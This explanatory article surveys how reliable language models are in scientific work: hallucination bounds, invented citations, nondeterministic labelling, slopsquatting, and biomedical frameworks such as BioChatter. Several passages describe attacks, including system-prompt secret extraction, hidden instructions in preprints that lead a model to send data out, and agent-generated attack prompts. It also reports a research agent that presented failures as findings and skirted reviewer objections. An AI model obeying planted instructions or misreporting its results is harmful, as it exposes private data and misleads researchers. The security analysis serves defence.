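External checks do the most to limit the effect of a model's errors. In formally checked mathematics, a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. If each attempt has a 0.37 probability of success and attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 99% of the time, and the checker will identify it. The model can make many errors without any of them reaching the finished proof. People still have to confirm that the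 formal statement means what they intended. No comparable program can confirm that a drug works on heart-muscle cells.

### Saying something new

*Innovation*, a May 2026 preprint by Das and Srivastava, shows that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting. Das and Srivastava call a model *innovative* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A hallucinating model must be innovative, because every training statement is true by assumption. Conversely, an innovative model almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

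Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, |U| the number of statements that the training data doesn't contain, and g(U) the total probability the model gives to those unseen statements. For a chosen failure probability *d* larger than K/|U|, the hallucination rate is, with a probability of at least 1 − *d*, at least

g(U) × (1 − K/(*d* × |U|))

With 1,000 true statements, a million unseen ones and *d* = 5%, the factor in brackets is 0.98, so a model that writes something new 10% of the time hallucinates at least 9.8% of the time.

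Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training data grows and eventually gives no minimum, so it remained possible that enough data would end hallucination. The new bound has no term that weakens it as the data grows. More data can still help by leaving fewer true statements unseen, but it does not help a model that keeps writing new statements.

Much of this result follows from how the framework defines truth. A statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training data could produce it, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. These assumptions are reasonable for birthdays, but they exclude the case a researcher would hope for, in which a model correctly works out something nobody has written down.

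The experiments don't settle whether the result applies to modern models. Das and Srivastava used simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. On invented biographies, the rates of innovation and hallucination were exactly equal, as one would expect of data without patterns. On customer reviews, the rates were close, but the judges assessed only whether a generated text could be a review, not whether it was true.

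One suggestion is to treat the collection used for retrieval as an extension of the training data. This removes some causes of unsupported claims, but the assistant can still combine two papers into a claim that neither makes. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document in its input, because software can in principle compare the model's output with the document. However, when the search finds nothing useful, a model trained on accuracy scores is still inclined to guess.

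An assistant that only quoted sentences from its passages would avoid invention almost completely, but it could not answer a question that requires combining two papers. The student could instead allow summaries and use a short program to check that every number in an answer appears in one of the eight passages and that every citation matches a paper in the collection. The program would catch an invented dose, but it would miss a real dose attached to the wrong drug.

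## How reliable these applications are in research work

A short program can check the literature assistant's citations because its collection is closed. Assistants that search the web or answer from memory have no fixed list to check against, and several groups have measured how often their references are wrong.

### Invented references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references models supplied were fabricated. At least one newer model does better. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 orthopaedic recommendations and checked the 2,736 references in its answers. They found that 7.1% were fabricated, but only 49.3% were correct in every detail, and only 28 of the 350 answers had no reference errors. The most common error was a wrong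 PubMed number, in 37% of references, which probably leads the reader to an unrelated paper.

Models with web access can invent addresses too. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems, all since superseded. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. Some of these addresses may once have been real, because the archive doesn't cover the whole web.

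The study concludes that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models that search once (10.7% against 4.8%). But it tested only two such agents, and one of them, Gemini, supplied most of the links. The other, OpenAI's, invented 3.5% of its addresses, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

Checking the links removes most of the dead ones. When the researchers gave three models a tool that tests each address, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links. The researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, and most worked. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

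### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't contain the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Another model then compared each claim with its source. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Links that worked | Sources on the right topic | Claims the source supported |
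|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They suspect that a model confuses its sources when it has to combine too many.

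The scoring was strict and probably exaggerates the problem. A citation at the end of a passage was treated as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and a claim failed if the judging model was uncertain. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judgments. The paper describes 130 test questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that the main comparison used 30. Even so, the gap between the rates of working links and supported claims is probably too wide to be due to the scoring alone.

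The student can estimate how often her own assistant's citations fail to support its claims by checking 50 citations from the log against the passages they cite. If five fail, the true rate is probably between 3% and 22%. Even this wide range is enough for her to tell her colleagues whether they need to open the papers.

### Invented references in published papers

Researchers catch some invented references before they publish, so the rates in papers are much lower. Zhao and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Some titles fail to match a database for other reasons, such as typing errors, so they counted only the excess over the rate before ChatGPT as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical papers), 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics,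 mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science). They estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives for 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and confirmed 4,046 as invented, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023. By 2025 the share had grown to one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

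*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two studies and notes that both found a steep rise. Their figures are hard to reconcile. In Zhao and colleagues' four archives, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, while the figure from Topaz's group, one paper in 458, is about 0.2%. Topaz's group counted only references that its system could identify individually as invented. About 91% of the system's flags were correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many invented references it missed. Zhao and colleagues' excess would also include titles that went unmatched for any other reason that has become more common since 2022. The figure from Topaz's group is therefore safer to treat as a minimum, and the true number may be much higher.

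Editors and reviewers stop few of these invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his group had flagged remained uncorrected.

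Audits of computing conferences give similar results:

- *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in about 300 of 17,842 papers (1.7%) from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.
- The company GPTZero checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 invented references in 53 of them (1.1%). The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51 papers and points out that GPTZero was promoting its own citation checker.
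- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), the newest audit, covers computing education. At SIGCSE TS, one of that field's conferences, invented references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. Such small counts can change a lot because of one careless author, and a single paper at another conference contained seven.

The literature assistant can repeat an invented reference that appears in one of its 4,000 papers. The citation check would miss this, because the paper the assistant cites is real.

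### Does specialisation help?

Vendors of specialised tools often promise fewer errors than a general chatbot makes. Magesh and colleagues tested this for law in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which was published in a journal in 2025. They put more than 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4, all of which have changed since. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or falsely claimed that a source supported it. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest rate of the legal tools, nearly twice that of the others, and answered accurately 42% of the time. GPT-4 had no legal database to search, so the legal tools' advantage over it may reflect retrieval more than any knowledge of law.

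The largest recent comparison comes from medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, with three general models on 620 real questions from doctors. In each comparison, a physician from the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table shows each system's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons.

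| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

These figures measure physicians' preferences, not error rates, and a physician can prefer one answer when both are correct or both are wrong. Physicians also tended to prefer the longer answer on accuracy, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

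OpenEvidence sent out the study's surveys, the questions came from its own platform, and about half of the 149 physicians had an account with it. It still led among physicians without an account and on questions from HealthBench, a public test, but by a smaller margin. Its largest lead was for the quality of its sources, although the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations. Feng and colleagues say their results contrast with those of another recent study. The evidence favours the specialised tool, but a comparison without the vendor's involvement would be much more convincing.

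The researchers also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. This is another reason to be cautious about studies that rely on a model as judge, such as Onweller and colleagues'.

A specialised product can lose its advantage by keeping an old base model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Doctorina, a clinical product made up of several agents. The agent that plays the doctor ran on OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, while the general models in the test included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Replacing the base model is easy, but the builder then has to retest the whole product.

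Specialisation seems most useful when it gives the model better sources. Even then, it does not guarantee reliable results, since some specialised research tools overlooked retractions.

### Labels that change with the run and the model

Researchers also use models to label data, for example to decide which abstracts report a dose or what type a cell is. A model can give the same item a different label on another day.

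Many researchers try to prevent this by setting the *temperature* to zero. A model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the temperature *T*:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Software therefore implements a temperature of zero by always choosing that token.

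The scores can still vary slightly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each step rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A provider's server processes requests from several customers together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. This rarely matters unless two tokens have almost equal scores. In that case, the model may select a different token, and the rest of the reply continues from it.

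In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. After they changed the software so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 replies were identical. Customers of a commercial model usually can't make that change. A one-word label has fewer chances to diverge than a long reply, so the variation should mostly affect borderline items. The student could label everything three times and have a person decide the items on which the runs disagree.

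Changing the model has a larger effect. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, repeated a published method for detecting hateful tweets. The original paper identified its model only as GPT-4, so they tried three OpenAI models with similar names. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tweets that were hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the model flagged.

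| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

Evertz and colleagues call the three models snapshots of GPT-4, though OpenAI sold the second as GPT-4 Turbo and the third as GPT-4.1. The newer two had a higher threshold for labelling text as hateful. For example, the oldest model labelled one tweet insulting an unvaccinated person as hateful, while the newest labelled it only as toxic.

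Suppose a researcher tracks 1,000 tweets a month, of which 200 are hateful each month. With these rates, the oldest model would flag about 188 tweets and gpt-4-0125-preview about 86. If the provider switched from the first to the second in April without notice, the published graph would show hate speech falling by more than half. The researcher could calculate the true number by multiplying the number of flagged tweets by precision and dividing by recall, but only after measuring both rates again on tweets labelled by hand.

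Unannounced model updates have already affected published work. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), one group of contributors recalls that it could no longer reproduce its own results while revising a paper, probably because the provider had changed the model. The group also cites tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 that gave different results three months later. Anyone who repeats such a study and gets a different answer can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the model has changed.

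The group recommends open-weight models, which a laboratory can store and rerun. Ray (2026), in *Reflections on the use of LLMs for cell annotation*, makes the same argument in criticising AICellType, a tool for identifying cell types that is presented as open source but relies mainly on a closed model. Researchers still need to describe a stored model exactly, because many people download *quantised* versions, which save memory by storing the model's parameters less precisely. Evertz and colleagues tried to make full and quantised versions of models reveal a secret from their system prompt. With one supplier's files for CodeLlama 7B, they succeeded in 19% of attempts on the full version and 58% to 70% on the quantised ones. With another supplier's files, moderate quantisation made little difference.

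The student should therefore record the exact model version, the prompt and the date, and keep the raw output. If she labelled two hundred abstracts by hand, she could check each new version against them in an hour.

### Nine pitfalls

The hate-speech test is part of a larger review, published in December 2025, of research on the security of language models or on their use in security. Evertz and colleagues checked all 72 such papers from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine common problems. Two people reviewed each paper independently and then discussed any disagreements. The counts below include papers in which a problem was partly or probably present.

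| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data in training | 47 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper applies results from one model to others | 34 | 5 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model misses part of it | 24 | 10 |
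| Prompt sensitivity | One prompt serves for everything, or is too vague | 23 | 5 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks training data taken from the internet | 20 | 0 |
| Inaccurate labels | A model labels the data and nobody checks its work | 15 | 9 |
| Model collapse | A model trains on the output of other models | At least 10 | 0 |

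All 72 papers had at least one of these problems, but the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances. Some of the problems are hard to avoid, and having one doesn't necessarily make a paper wrong.

Four case studies measured the possible damage. The first, on model versions, produced the results for tweets and secrets described above. For data leakage, the researchers added a fifth of the test data to a small model's training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. They then looked for real leakage by giving seven models the first half of 100 functions and 100 change descriptions from a public dataset. No model completed any of them. This doesn't rule out leakage, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. But it suggests some caution about the 27 papers that the review lists as probably affected,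 because that label could be based on dates alone.

The third study found that about half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets were longer than 512 tokens, the limit of some models in the reviewed papers. Those models can't find flaws in code beyond that limit. Most current models accept far longer inputs, so this pitfall should matter less now. In the fourth study, researchers trained a small coding model ten times in a row, each time on the previous version's output, and its code became increasingly erratic. Developers normally mix in human-written data, so the experiment is an extreme case.

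Some of the security results described earlier have the same weaknesses. Ogundoyin and colleagues had to ask custom GPTs which model they ran on, and Dahal and Xiong tested planted passages mainly on one small model. The percentages they report may not apply to a 2026 application, even if the attacks still work.

### Agents that carry out whole projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

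For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and processors for experiments. It ran in OpenClaw, the assistant software whose skill marketplace attackers had targeted. The agent reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset a paper. The researchers patched one bug in OpenClaw but gave no other engineering help. They also extended the original five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

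The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had started with sensible ideas, similar to their own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. On the persona question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It then presented its failures as findings, and one reviewer objected that a few unsuccessful signals don't show that no signal would work.

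More resources would probably not have helped, since the agent spent less than half of its model budget in both runs. It had a second agent review its drafts. The second agent rejected them every time and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the first agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of changing the research. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, despite explicit instructions.

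Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. For now, the findings are reasonable evidence that agents in mid-2026 were much better at the engineering than at judging what the results showed.

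The researchers found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented its experiments, but its work could still mislead a laboratory. Suppose the postdoctoral researcher asks an agent whether a drug affects a certain gene. She may get tidy code, reproducible results and a confident "no" based on too few samples, and then drop a good idea.

### Package names an attacker can register

Attackers can exploit some of the errors that models make on their own. Most programs use packages that other people have published in a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and a single command installs one. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Anyone can then register that name, for free and without review, and upload malware under it, an attack known as *slopsquatting*. The next user whose model invents the same name may install the malware.

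Spracklen and colleagues measured the underlying error in 16 models from 2023 and 2024 for a 2025 conference paper. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov repeated their test with the same prompts on five newer models.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of code | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented packages, commercial models | 5.2% on average | 3.6% to 5.0% |
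| Invented packages, open models | 21.7% on average | 4.8% (one model) |

The percentages are shares of all packages the models named. Commercial models have improved little by this measure. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others, but one model is not enough evidence that open models in general have caught up. Churilov chose some cheaper models and ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

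Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the replies contained at least one invented name. If requests are independent, a researcher who asks for code 100 times has about an 89% to 97% chance of receiving at least one. Few of these names are dangerous, since someone had registered only about 1% of them within six months, and not necessarily with bad intent. Churilov's list of names was accidentally public for those six months, but people registered the names on it no faster than unpublished ones.

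At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed, and someone registered another with malware after the test. An attacker would choose names that come up often. All five models invented the same 104 names, so registering one of them could reach customers of several companies.

Checking that a suggested package exists before installing it gives no protection once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small coding models that a laboratory might run on its own computer. Half of the package names the models made up already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or as lookalikes of well-known ones.

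If the literature assistant runs its graph-drawing code in a sandbox without network access, it can't install anything. The student's laptop is more exposed, because a coding agent there may run the installation command itself. She can limit the agent to a list of packages with exact versions, and check a new package's age, owner and documentation before adding it to the list.

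## Shared frameworks and shared tests

The checks recommended so far would take the student weeks to write, and many other laboratories are probably writing the same ones. Each team builds its own PubMed connection, system prompt and citation check, and few have time to test these parts or keep them up to date. Laboratories could instead write the parts once and share the work of testing and maintaining them.

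A common interface could save laboratories from writing the same database connectors repeatedly. Most biological databases accept requests from programs, but each has its own formats and conventions. A team that wants a model to use ten databases usually has to write ten connectors, as Julio Saez-Rodriguez of the European Bioinformatics Institute explains in EMBL's *Connecting AI to biology*. *MCPmed*, which calls on bioinformatics services to adopt MCP, adds that the services differ in how users log in and how they split long results into pages. If twenty laboratories each write ten connectors, they have 200 to maintain, whereas ten servers with a common interface could be enough for all of them.

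### BioChatter

In *A platform for the biomedical application of large language models*, Lobentanzer, Feng and colleagues (2025) criticise the two usual options, commercial platforms and custom tools. Commercial platforms don't disclose enough for others to reproduce a result, and they may reuse their customers' data. Building a custom tool requires skills in programming, data management and machine learning that most biomedical researchers lack. The paper presents BioChatter, an open-source Python library that provides the common parts of a custom tool ready-made.

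The library gives a builder one set of commands for many models, whether a company hosts them or the laboratory runs them itself. If the student's provider withdrew her base model, she could switch to another without rewriting her code, but she would have to retest the assistant. For retrieval, BioChatter connects to vector databases and to *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as links between items, such as a gene and the disease in which it is altered. Other modules call outside services, such as the sequence-comparison program BLAST. The model fills in the details of a request, and code written for that service sends it. This leaves less room for error than letting the model write the whole request.

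Builders can also combine several agents, for example to check facts or to improve a database query after seeing its results. The developers warn that complex combinations need thorough evaluation. Two ready-made web interfaces are available, one for quick prototypes and one with more features. Many changes, such as a new system prompt, often require editing only a simple configuration file.

BioChatter supports four arrangements, which differ in where the model and the data are.

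| Model | Database | The developers' label |
|---|---|---|
| A company's service, or an open model on a public host | Public | Economical, for development |
| A commercial model that the laboratory hosts | The laboratory's own, in the cloud | Semi-secure, more controlled |
| An open model on an in-house server | The laboratory's own, on site | Semi-secure, full control |
| An open model on the user's computer | On the same computer | Fully secure, full control |

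The labels mainly describe how much control the laboratory has over where its data goes. "Fully secure" is too strong, because a hidden instruction in a preprint can still get a local model to send data out through its tools.

### What BioChatter's query test measured

Test results go out of date when a provider changes a model or a builder changes a prompt. BioChatter's developers therefore maintain a *living benchmark*, a shared set of tests that they rerun and extend as models and applications change. Whenever they add a feature, they write tests for it based on cases from the community. The tests run automatically on every included model with different settings, and a public website shows the results. A laboratory can use the results to choose a model for a particular task and to notice when a newer model does worse at it.

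In one of these tests, a model wrote queries to a knowledge graph. If a researcher asks which drugs act on genes altered in her patients' disease, for example, a correct query has to name the three kinds of item (drug, gene and disease), the two kinds of link between them, and the particular disease. In the basic version, the model received a complete description of the graph and wrote the query unaided. In the other, BioChatter led it through several steps. The score was the share of query components that were correct, averaged over two tasks.

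The mean score was 0.486 for the model alone and 0.844 with BioChatter. The share of queries that were entirely correct could be lower. If a query has six components and errors are independent, all six would be right about 36% of the time with BioChatter and 1% without it. Errors probably cluster in certain queries, so the real shares may be higher than these estimates.

The paper gives N = 150 for a comparison across all models, sizes and quantisation levels. Judging by the reported statistics, this is the total for both versions, or about 75 results each. Many of these come from variants of the same model, so they are not all independent. The gap is still large enough to show that BioChatter helped with these two tasks. Newer models may write better queries unaided, which would narrow the gap.

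The test involved no attacker, and better queries don't make an application secure or its science sound. Even a perfect query will return a link from a retracted paper if the graph contains one. Use by working researchers would be more informative. According to EMBL's *BioChatter*, the team planned to try BioChatter in the database of Open Targets, a partnership that looks for drug targets.

### A registry for biomedical tools

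Kuehl, Schaub and colleagues (2025) introduced a registry of MCP servers for biomedical research in *BioContextAI is a community hub for agentic biomedical systems*. It would have been a better place for the student to look for a PubMed server than a general directory. In November 2025 it listed more than 40 servers with hundreds of tools, according to scverse (2025), a community that develops biological analysis software. That was far fewer than the tens of thousands of MCP servers elsewhere, though the number has probably changed since.

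The registry catalogues servers with documentation and standardised descriptions. It reportedly also requires a biomedical purpose, an open-source licence and free academic use, and doesn't endorse the servers it lists. Builders should check the current rules. These requirements make a server easier to find and inspect but don't show that it is safe. Saez-Rodriguez, who helped develop the registry, points out that the servers often come from third parties rather than from the databases they connect to. He also calls security and long-term upkeep unsolved problems.

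Malte Kuehl, who led the project, says that a report on an unfamiliar gene used to take him hours and now takes minutes in the background. This is a developer's impression, not a measurement. Aarhus University's *New AI platform aims to make biomedical research faster and more precise* discloses that he part-owns a company that advises a data-infrastructure firm. Kuehl warns that hallucinations are unavoidable and that experts must make the important decisions.

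### Keeping private data inside an institution

Biorouter, a free program from the Baranzini Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, lets researchers use local, institutional and commercial models in one place. It is designed to keep private data from reaching the commercial models. A chat that uses private data or a private model becomes permanently private. Biorouter never sends that chat to a model outside the institution, and public chats can't access it.

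The rule is well chosen because it doesn't depend on the user remembering that she pasted in a patient record forty messages earlier. However, the program's developers promise only that private chats don't go to outside *models*. A private chat that uses a web-page tool or connects to a third-party MCP server might still leak data through the tool or server. A hospital would need to test this before relying on the developers' promise.

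Laboratories can also share Biorouter workflows, which are files that combine instructions, extensions, skills and a choice of model but contain no patient records. Each hospital runs the same workflow on its own patients' data, which is a good way to repeat a study without moving the data. But a workflow is also a third-party add-on, so a harmful instruction in it would run at every hospital that installed it, with access to that hospital's records.

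*An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* describes the same laboratory's MedCP, which connects a model to the records and displays every database query for an expert to review. The project has published its test questions and scoring sheets, including those for failed cases. The failed cases are especially useful to other builders because they show which kinds of question to avoid.

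### BioEVAL

A single laboratory would struggle to write a good test for a whole field. Twenty-two research groups in North America, Europe and Asia contributed 608 items to BioEVAL, a bioengineering benchmark published in September 2026.

| Task | Items | Best result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 380, of which 359 counted | 90% correct | The researchers withheld 21 questions after the test |
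| Write the abstract of a paper | 218 | Similarity of 0.72 to the real abstract | A high score doesn't rule out wrong numbers |
| Interpret experimental images and graphs | 10 | 8 correct | One question changes the result by ten percentage points |

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) ran the tests in *BioEVAL* between November 2025 and February 2026, so newer models have since overtaken those they used. After the tests, experts from 17 groups reviewed the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, mixed with 20 that every model had answered correctly. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the hard questions and five of the easy ones. Some of the hard questions were ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer, so the models' apparent failures were partly due to flaws in the test.

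Withholding these 21 questions made little difference to the best score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90% corresponds to 323 of 359 questions. On all 380, it would have scored between 86% and 91%, depending on how many of the 16 withheld hard questions it got right. The 340 questions outside the audit are a bigger concern. If they need changes as often as the easy questions in the audit did, about 85 of them have problems, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate and some of the changes may be small.

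The abstract-writing scores need even more caution. The software compares the general meaning of two texts and is largely insensitive to the size of numbers and the direction of an effect. An abstract that states ten times the correct dose could therefore score almost as well as an accurate one. Pairs of real abstracts from different papers on the same research question scored 0.43 on average, so part of any score reflects only a shared subject.

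BioEVAL is most useful to a laboratory that needs to run a model locally. GPT-oss-20B, which can run on a consumer graphics card, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, only five percentage points below the best model. Combining models helped little because they share many errors. The best five-model vote, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, reached 92.5%. None of the tasks measured resistance to attack, so a laboratory has to test a local model's resistance separately.

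### The Argonne proposal

In March 2026, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States proposed a way to create such security tests. They argue that general tests are poorly suited to science. A dangerous request may look harmless to anyone without a biologist's knowledge, and standard tests rarely cover attacks such as overloading a shared research computer. Developers can also train a model to pass well-known tests without making it much safer.

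In their design, several AI agents write the tests together:

1. An organising agent receives a scientific field, a type of attack and the number of examples wanted.
2. An agent with expertise in that field suggests plausible scenarios.
3. An attacking agent turns the scenarios into draft prompts.
4. A refining agent scores each draft for clarity, effectiveness and subtlety, and returns it for improvement if its *lowest* score is below a threshold.
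5. A quality-control agent removes near-duplicates, tries the remaining prompts on several models and checks them against existing safety filters.

The lowest score matters because an average can hide a fault. A prompt with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 averages 0.73, but if the 0.4 is for subtlety, a model might easily recognise the prompt as an attack. People can review prompts that fail the final checks.

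The prompts would then support three layers of defence. One layer keeps attacking the system to find new weaknesses. Another is a model that is trained on the successful attacks, does the main reasoning and protects the messages between agents. The outermost layer screens users' requests and checks the answers for unsupported claims, dangerous advice, personal data and harmful code.

The proposal is conceptual. The paper shows a few examples of older models complying with such prompts but gives no success rates and no measurements of the defences. The researchers say they are building prototypes and will later publish figures on how well the defences protect and how much computing they use. A laboratory can use their list of threats now but should see those figures before relying on the defences.

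The design also has weaknesses that measurements should address. It keeps only prompts that work often enough on the models used to select them, so the success rate on the finished test will exaggerate how vulnerable those models are. The researchers also intend to use the same collection to train and evaluate the protective model. Without a separate set of unseen attacks, they would repeat the overfitting they criticise in other tests. Finally, the outer layer screens what the user types, but an attack on the literature assistant would more likely arrive in a retrieved paper, after that check.

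### One flaw in every copy

A flaw in a common library affects every application that uses it. Suppose 40 laboratories each write their own connector, and each has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake. On average, four laboratories are vulnerable. If they share a better-tested connector with a 2% chance of such a mistake, the average falls to 0.8, but there is now a 2% chance that all 40 are vulnerable. An attacker also has more reason to look for a flaw that would give access to all 40 laboratories.

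Sharing still seems the better choice if the shared code actually gets more testing, because one fix can protect all its users. Keeping the shared parts small and giving each one little access helps. BioContextAI's Meta MCP instead provides one gateway to all the installable servers in the registry. This saves room in the model's input, since descriptions of hundreds of tools would take up many thousands of tokens, but it also gives an agent access to tools from many publishers. According to BioContextAI's documentation, the gateway uses a second language model to write the tool calls, so the laboratory has to trust that model and its provider too.

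### Who keeps the code alive

Shared frameworks can lose maintainers when grants end or volunteers move on. The BioChatter paper names more than 40 consortium members but credits one person, Sebastian Lobentanzer, with conceiving and developing the platform, and others with particular parts. He and Saez-Rodriguez also co-wrote the BioContextAI paper, so the two projects depend partly on the same people.

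The alternative is often worse, since a tool that one doctoral student maintains may not outlast her thesis. BioChatter goes back at least to May 2023, when Lobentanzer, Feng and colleagues (2023) posted a preprint with the same title. Because the code is open, another group could also take it over, although it would need to find the time.

Maintenance can also conflict with reproducibility. BioContextAI's *Security Policy* provides for security updates only to the latest version of its knowledge server, so a laboratory that keeps an old version to reproduce a published result gets no security fixes. The student could keep the old version in an isolated environment for reruns and use the latest one for daily work.

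### Public code and secret questions

Open code lets attackers search for flaws and test attacks on a private copy. But secrecy offers less protection than it seems to, as the leaked instructions of custom GPTs showed. Closed code also keeps out reviewers who might find flaws before attackers do. BioContextAI has a policy of asking people to report serious flaws privately, which gives the developers a chance to fix them before attackers learn the details.

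Test questions are different, because publishing them can make the test useless. A model that would otherwise get 70% of the questions right scores 79% if 30% of them were in its training data and it memorised the answers. Ye and colleagues therefore control access to the full set of questions and answers. This makes it harder for outsiders to spot bad questions, and the audit suggests there are more to find. The researchers acknowledge that the arrangement leaves too much authority with the coordinating team and want a review panel drawn from several institutions.

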